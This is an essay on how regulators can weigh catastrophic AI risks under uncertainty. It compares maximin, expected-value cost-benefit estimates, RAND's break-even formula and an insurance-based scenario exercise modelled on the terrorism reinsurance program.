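Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, adds nothing to cost-benefit analysis when expected harm already justifies removing the worst outcome. It matters most when the probabilities are unknown. The philosopher John Rawls thought that, even then, the rule applied only if the chooser cared little about gains beyond a guaranteed minimum and the other options had unacceptable worst outcomes. Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy and added that the threat must be realistic.

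AI in general does not meet Rawls's condition about gains. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A narrow restriction could meet it. For instance, if a model refused to help make viruses more contagious, most users would lose nothing, though some vaccine researchers would lose something.

Past uses of maximin are a reason for caution. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for it, and the philosopher Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. People dreaded both technologies, and maximin gave them a respectable way to justify that dread without asking how likely a disaster was.

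Maximin can also waste money or lives. A regulator following it would ban a new technology that would bring at best $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst a net loss of $10 million. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown odds, along with other serious hazards whose odds it knows, some as high as 90%. A society following maximin could spend everything on one or two of the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for hazards that are almost certain to occur.

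Maximin gives no answer when both options have equally bad worst outcomes. Releasing a biology model might help someone cause a pandemic, while withholding it might delay the vaccine for a different one. If either pandemic could kill a large share of humanity, the worst outcomes are about equally bad.

Treating all the possible probabilities as equally likely does not solve the problem either. Suppose a regulator knows only that the yearly chance of the disaster in the first table lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Spreading belief evenly over that range gives an average of about 1 in 200, or 50,000 expected deaths a year. Spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold interval gets equal weight, gives about 1 in 690, or 14,500 deaths. Both methods are ways to represent ignorance, but the first estimate is more than three times the second.

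Sunstein's own proposal is more practical. Even without probabilities, regulators can often tell how much worse one worst case is than another and how much they would give up to avoid it. He also thinks total ignorance is rare and regulators can usually put some bounds on the probability. If every value within the bounds favors the same choice, they do not need a better estimate. The bounds in the example fall on both sides of 1 in 2,000, so they do not settle the decision. But regulators then only have to judge whether there is good reason to think the probability is below 1 in 2,000, instead of finding its exact value, which is impossible.

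He ends by endorsing strong protective measures against catastrophes with unknown odds, including those from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That attitude is too relaxed for AI systems that save lives, since an unnecessary precaution in the example would cause 5,000 deaths a year.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

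Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the appeal to future generations would require people alive today to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, which voters would reject. They think the interests of people now alive already justify far more spending on prevention than governments undertake.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

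1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 17%

At a constant rate, the probability of catastrophe is about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so an average American's risk of dying from these causes over the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Suppose a program cut the chance of a global catastrophe over a decade by 0.1 percentage points. By a rough calculation, it would save about 190,000 American lives on average (340 million × 0.001 × 5/9). American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so the program would be worth up to $1.9 trillion, or $190 billion a year, without counting anyone abroad or in the future. If the reduction were ten times smaller, spending $19 billion a year would still be justified.

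*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. By the same valuation, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount could justify spending 5% of national income a year. In most of the scenarios Jones modeled, spending at least 1% was worthwhile even with no weight on future generations.

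These calculations treat probability and severity in the same way for every danger, so a danger doesn't count for more because it is frightening. But the inputs are weak. Shulman and Thornley describe the AI estimates as the most speculative and note that machine learning researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were reworded. They argue that the estimates need not be accurate as long as the risks exceed some low value. That is persuasive for cheap measures. For expensive ones, the crucial number is how much the spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If a program removed only a tenth of Jones's 1% risk, the justified spending would fall from 5% of national income to 0.5%.

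The argument also supports spending on protective measures much more clearly than withholding AI. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories, which would also help against natural outbreaks. A government can fund all of these without withholding a useful AI system from anyone.

Jackson and Frelinger's October 2025 report for RAND, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, considers events ranging from industrial accidents to extinction. RAND summarizes the approach as asking what would have to be true for efforts at prevention, mitigation and response to be worth their cost. In a simple version, a measure costs C a year and prevents a share r of disasters that each do damage L. It breaks even when the yearly chance of a disaster is

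p = C/(r × L)

The table applies the formula to a measure that costs $1 billion a year and prevents a tenth of disasters, valuing each life at $10 million and ignoring other damage.

| Disaster | Damage | Frequency at which the measure breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial accident with 20 deaths | $200 million | 50 a year |
| Attack with 3,000 deaths, like September 11 | $30 billion | Once every 3 years |
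| Pandemic with 10 million deaths | $100 trillion | Once in 10,000 years |

The same measure would not be worth its cost against industrial accidents but would be well worth it against a pandemic, even a very unlikely one. If it prevented only one pandemic in a hundred, it would break even if pandemics occurred once in 1,000 years. Using the formula restrains dread because advocates must state how well a measure works as well as how terrible the disaster would be. For a decision to withhold a system, C has to include the lives the system would have saved, so withholding the system that prevents 5,000 deaths a year has a C of $50 billion, not $1 billion.

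Some measures make sense at almost any probability of catastrophe because they do so little harm. In a 2026 paper for RAND, Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators keep manual backups, limit what AI agents may do, and be able to cut off one misbehaving system without shutting down a whole data center. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that government rules should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be cheap or useful even if the feared risks prove unlikely. Such measures avoid the choice between ignoring a possible catastrophe and giving up AI's benefits, though they may be too weak if the danger is large.

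### Pairing scenarios with loss estimates

All these methods assume that analysts can at least list the disasters. Carpenter and colleagues think this is the main difficulty with frontier AI, because some harms have neither happened nor occurred to anyone. They divide possible events into those people have observed, those people have imagined and those nobody has thought of, and propose a routine for moving events out of the last group. They call it dark speculation:

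1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or part of government, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who did what and where someone could have stopped it.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates as real events occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and starts again with a new one.

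The mathematics comes from insurance. If disasters of a given type happen λ times a year and do damage ξ each, on average, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. Based on an analysis of their model, Carpenter and colleagues favor keeping the writers separate from the underwriters, working on several kinds of risk in parallel, and writing stories with enough causal detail to suggest how to prevent the disaster.

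*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government set up an exercise for AI like the one the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Every year since 2016, under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program that Congress created after the September 11 attacks, insurers have estimated what they would have to pay in a specific attack scenario. One scenario had a car bomb spread radioactive cesium through Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and gave the exact street corner. The 2026 scenario combined a hijacked cargo plane crashing into data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The paper reports that more than 90% of the relevant insurers respond and that the terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

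They expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The terrorism exercise provides little evidence for this, because insurers in it estimate losses and not probabilities. Insurers have shown that they can estimate the damage from a disaster that has never happened. It is not known whether they can estimate its probability, which is the harder part of the task for AI.

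Detailed stories may even increase dread. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, one group of professional forecasters judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. An invasion followed by a break in relations cannot be more likely than a break in relations for any reason, but the forecasters gave it a higher probability. An underwriter who reads a gripping account of an AI disaster could make the same mistake. Underwriters should estimate the probability of a whole class of events, such as any attack that contaminates a city center, before they read the story.

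Adding up the estimates is also difficult. Suppose underwriters consider 50 separate scenarios that would each kill 10 million people, and give each a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. Each scenario looks negligible beside a steady harm of 5,000 deaths a year, but together they have a chance of about 1 in 2,000, which is the break-even point where expected deaths equal the steady harm. Dismissing scenarios one at a time would therefore hide a real danger. But splitting one disaster into ten similar stories would multiply the apparent risk by ten if underwriters gave each story the probability of the whole.

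Insured losses also leave out much of what people fear. The Atlanta exercise required insurers to count only medical expenses when estimating claims for injured workers, and no insurance policy covers the end of democratic government or of humanity. A version of the exercise for AI would need separate estimates of deaths and other harms that insurers do not cover.

The proposal is still worth trying, because it requires few resources and even a poor estimate of damage may reveal a useful precaution. Its organizers could test the probabilities by asking the same underwriters to forecast smaller, more frequent events, such as cloud outages caused by AI agents, and scoring the forecasts each year. Bad scores would be a strong reason not to rely on the underwriters, though good scores would not prove that they could judge a 1 in 100,000 risk.
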